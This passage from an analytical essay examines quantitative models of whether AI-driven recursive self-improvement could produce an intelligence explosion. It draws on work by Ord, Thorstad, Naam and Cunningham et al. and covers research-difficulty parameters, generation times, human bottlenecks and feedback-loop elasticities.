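A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ sets the overall speed. The parameter λ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number doubles the pace of research if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes", and it happens because researchers duplicate one another's work or have trouble coordinating. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out". If β is zero, the same number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate for ever. If β is 0.5, the growth rate they produce halves whenever A quadruples.

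The figures for Moore's law give a rough value for β. Since growth held steady at 35 per cent a year while research effort rose by 6.8 per cent, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty. With λ at 1, β is then 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.19. If the number of researchers had stopped growing, each doubling would have taken about 14 per cent longer than the one before. Doubling times would run 2 years, 2.3, 2.6 and so on, reaching nearly eight years after ten doublings. Technology would slow down considerably without more people, but it would not reach a ceiling. These data probably don't support a stronger form of the dependence version.

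The forecast changes if machines do the research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord describes a recent model in which A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour it gets from each unit of computing. The number of researchers is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power available for research. Replacing L in the equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

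With C constant, this is the power equation that defines exponential and hyperbolic growth. If λ is greater than β, the gains from extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty, so the exponent is above 1 and A goes to infinity at a finite date. If λ equals β, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth is slower than exponential.

The difference between the two sides of that line is very large. If λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.2, and swapping the two values makes it 0.8. In both cases A starts at 1 and the constant in front is 1 per year.

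| Years | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the highest value is only about 12 per cent above the exponential. Four years later, the highest is infinite and the lowest is 32.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites the 18-fold rise in research effort as evidence against an intelligence explosion. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the slow fish near the surface first. He grants that machines would handle a large stock of knowledge better than people do, but argues that easy discoveries become scarce no matter who does the research. Even a small decline in productivity would become very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

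He is right that ideas would get harder to find for machines too. But in this model the machines' labour also compounds, and the data on Moore's law suggest that it could grow faster than the difficulty. If the number of machine researchers rose in step with transistor counts, it would grow by 35 per cent a year, whereas growth of 6.8 per cent was enough to offset the rising difficulty. The exponent would be 1 + 1 − 0.19, or 1.81, well above the threshold. Even the 352-fold figure for Intel and AMD implies that difficulty rose by only 13.6 per cent a year. The finding that ideas get harder to find is therefore compatible with a singularity in the model, as long as machines do all the work.

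That calculation assumes labour is the only thing research needs. Chip designers also need ever more expensive factories, and software researchers need computing power for experiments. If these don't grow along with labour, extra researchers will have to wait for them, and λ will be well below 1.

Ord adds that the model describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because the number of researchers keeps growing while their quality stays the same. AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

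### Does intelligence improve itself in proportion?

Chalmers relied on what he called the proportionality thesis to get from more researchers to better ones. As Thorstad reports it, the thesis is that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. If each machine can design a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor will be about 117 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if each gain is only nine-tenths as large as the last (10 per cent, 9, 8.1 and so on), intelligence never reaches three times the starting level, however many successors there are.

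Chalmers thought the gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. He argued that even among humans, a relatively small difference in design ability produces a large difference in results. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important.

Thorstad has two objections to this example. First, it samples a single, very early moment in the history of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Returns can be high at the start of a field, but an explosion needs them to stay high through many rounds of improvement. Second, the example treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have designed a computer. The gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was also not obviously small, since his work is evidence that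 it was large.

Both objections succeed and leave the thesis with little support. Thorstad makes a similar point about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that intelligence would grow quickly if people and machines put a lot of effort into improving it while it was easy to improve. Bostrom suggested, for example, that engineers could make a system more capable by training it on a much larger library. Thorstad finds this plausible but sees no reason to expect such improvements to continue long enough to produce the growth in Bostrom's model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

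Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The result for chess and Go depends on measuring skill with Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, but the other three fields don't use Elo.

None of this shows how soon the gains would run out. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of that intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next successor would be only 19 per cent more intelligent than that one, and the gains would keep shrinking, adding up to one more doubling in total. Naam concludes that there would be no takeoff. Felten's T log T came from a similar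 doubt about returns.

Naam's ceiling depends heavily on the square. In his example, each improvement factor is the previous one raised to the power 0.5 (2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on). With a power of 0.9, the factors would shrink much more slowly (2, 1.87, 1.75 and so on) and together multiply the first AI's intelligence by 512. There would still be diminishing returns and a ceiling, so the proportionality thesis would still be false. But some of the singularity proponents Thorstad cites require machines only a hundred to a thousand times as intelligent as people, and this process would reach that range. Refuting the thesis therefore doesn't rule out everything its defenders wanted to prove with it.

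### How long each round takes

In models that use differential equations, every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, an AI system helps design its successor, which can help with the next design only after engineers have trained and tested it. Ord shows that whether a singularity occurs depends more on how long each round takes (the generation time) than on how much it achieves.

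His theorem covers any process that improves in separate rounds. The process reaches infinity at a finite date if it meets two conditions, and only then:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up without bound.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations will be finished by any given date. Each one adds a finite amount, so the level is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, the level can't rise by more than that total, even after infinitely many generations.

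Shorter rounds alone are not enough for a singularity. The table compares a process whose nth round takes 1/n years with one whose nth round takes 1/2ⁿ years.

| Rounds completed | Years needed at 1/n | Years needed at 1/2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | just under 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | just under 1 |

The generation time approaches zero in both columns. If round n takes 1/2ⁿ years, infinitely many rounds finish within a year, as in the series behind Solomonoff's law. But the total time grows without limit if round n takes 1/n years, so only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date.

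If every round takes the same time, no rate of improvement can produce a singularity. For example, if each round adds the square of the current level, a level that starts at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over five rounds. The same rule gives hyperbolic growth in a differential equation. In rounds, the growth is still far faster than exponential, but the level is finite after every round.

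The word "singularity" can be a poor guide to the size of a change. Ord compares two processes, and the one without a singularity would change the world much sooner. In that process, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after about two years, though it never reaches infinity in a finite time. In the other process, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. This produces a singularity about a hundred years after the start, but A rises by only about 14 in the first million rounds, which take more than 13 years.

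Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or machines can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better way to train AI models takes months. An AI can take only seconds to revise the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions. But if the model itself stays the same, those revisions will soon have little left to improve.

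He therefore considers a sequence of phases more plausible than a singularity:

1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
2. Machines take over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
4. AI approaches some ceiling and growth levels off.

An invented example shows the effect of a minimum generation time. Suppose each round doubles A, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Without a minimum, A becomes infinite after ten years. If no round can take less than a month, growth becomes an ordinary exponential after about nine years and two months. By the end of the tenth year, A has grown about 8.6-billion-fold, compared with 1,024-fold if every round had taken 12 months. The minimum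 removes the singularity but leaves nearly all of the acceleration, unless a ceiling stops growth earlier.

The ceiling could be far below the limits of intelligence. Ord lists several limits that progress could reach sooner, including those of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data, as well as flaws in the AI that starts the process.

Observers would also struggle to tell during the second phase whether a singularity was coming. Suppose an AI's monthly growth went from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30, and kept rising by ten percentage points a month. A would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite on every date. Yet someone applying the power equation to the first three figures would infer hyperbolic growth. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, since the growth of A alone can't show whether a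 singularity is coming.

He warns against taking comfort from this. If AI sped up its own development by a constant factor of ten, the curve would keep its shape and have no singularity. But the world would get a decade's worth of progress every year, and would have much less time to find out what each new system does before the next one arrives.

### The work that people still do

A tenfold speed-up is itself hard to achieve while people do part of the work. Let s be the share of research time that machines take over, and let them do it m times as fast as people did. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by

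1 / (1 − s + s/m)

If 80 per cent of the work runs ten times faster, the time needed falls to 0.2 + 0.08, or 28 per cent of what it was, so the whole process is about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast machines could not make it more than five times faster, because the remaining 20 per cent takes as long as before.

| Share of work that machines do | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
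|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Machines would have to do more than 90 per cent of the work to reach Ord's factor of ten. Human limits can therefore hold back research long after machines have taken over most of it, and then quickly become less important. Increasing the machines' share of the work from 50 to 80 per cent raises the upper limit on the speed-up from 2 to 5 times, whereas increasing it from 90 to 99 per cent raises the limit from 10 to 100 times.

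Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue that a single bottleneck is enough to slow self-improvement. The bottlenecks he describes are mostly physical and would cause delays even if machines did all the thinking. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and he doesn't expect all of that to become thousands of times faster overnight.

The formula overstates the limit on real research in one respect, because it assumes that people organise the work as before. When one kind of work becomes easier, researchers can do more of it to reduce how much they need of the other kind. They might run a thousand simulations to choose the one experiment worth doing in a laboratory. They might also hire more people for the tasks that machines can't do. The cap is therefore a good guide to the first effects of automation, but a weaker one once laboratories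 have had time to reorganise.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, its AI system, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress over that time.

The formula suggests that nobody should have expected a large speedup. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work infinitely fast and everything else stayed the same, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The comparison is rough, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and people still spend time supervising the work it does lead. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Still, the share's rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months matters more than its present effect on speed, because most of the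 speedup comes as the share nears 100 per cent.

Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he reads AI performance on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI systems are doing more of the routine research work without getting much better at the parts that are hardest to automate, and those parts limit how fast research can go.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) allow for this possibility by separating narrow abilities from broad ones. An AI might keep getting better at tests of AI research without improving at other valuable work. They model progress as a set of feedback loops and describe each link in a loop by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities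 around each loop.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems that are 1 per cent better raise research output by 0.5 per cent, and that 1 per cent more research output makes AI 0.8 per cent better. The product of these two effects is 0.4, so an initial improvement of 1 per cent leads to another 0.4 per cent, then 0.16, and so on. The gains shrink towards zero and total about 1.7 per cent. If the product were above 1, each pass through the loop would add more than the one before, and the acceleration would sustain itself.

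Cunningham and colleagues estimate from existing data that the loops are not yet strong enough for that, though they seem to be getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It is consistent with Anthropic's figures, which show much more automation but no doubling of the pace. However, it only estimates how strong the loops are now. Ord's theorem implies that measurements over a short period can't show where the process will end, since a loop can strengthen as machines take over more tasks or weaken as ideas get harder to find.

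Small errors in estimating the product also matter more as it approaches 1. In the single-loop example, a product of 0.4 turns a 1 per cent improvement into 1.7 per cent, a product of 0.9 turns it into 10 per cent, and a product of 0.95 turns it into 20 per cent. At 1 the total has no limit. Present measurements of AI ability are too rough to distinguish values this close, so researchers may not be able to tell whether the loop is about to sustain itself.
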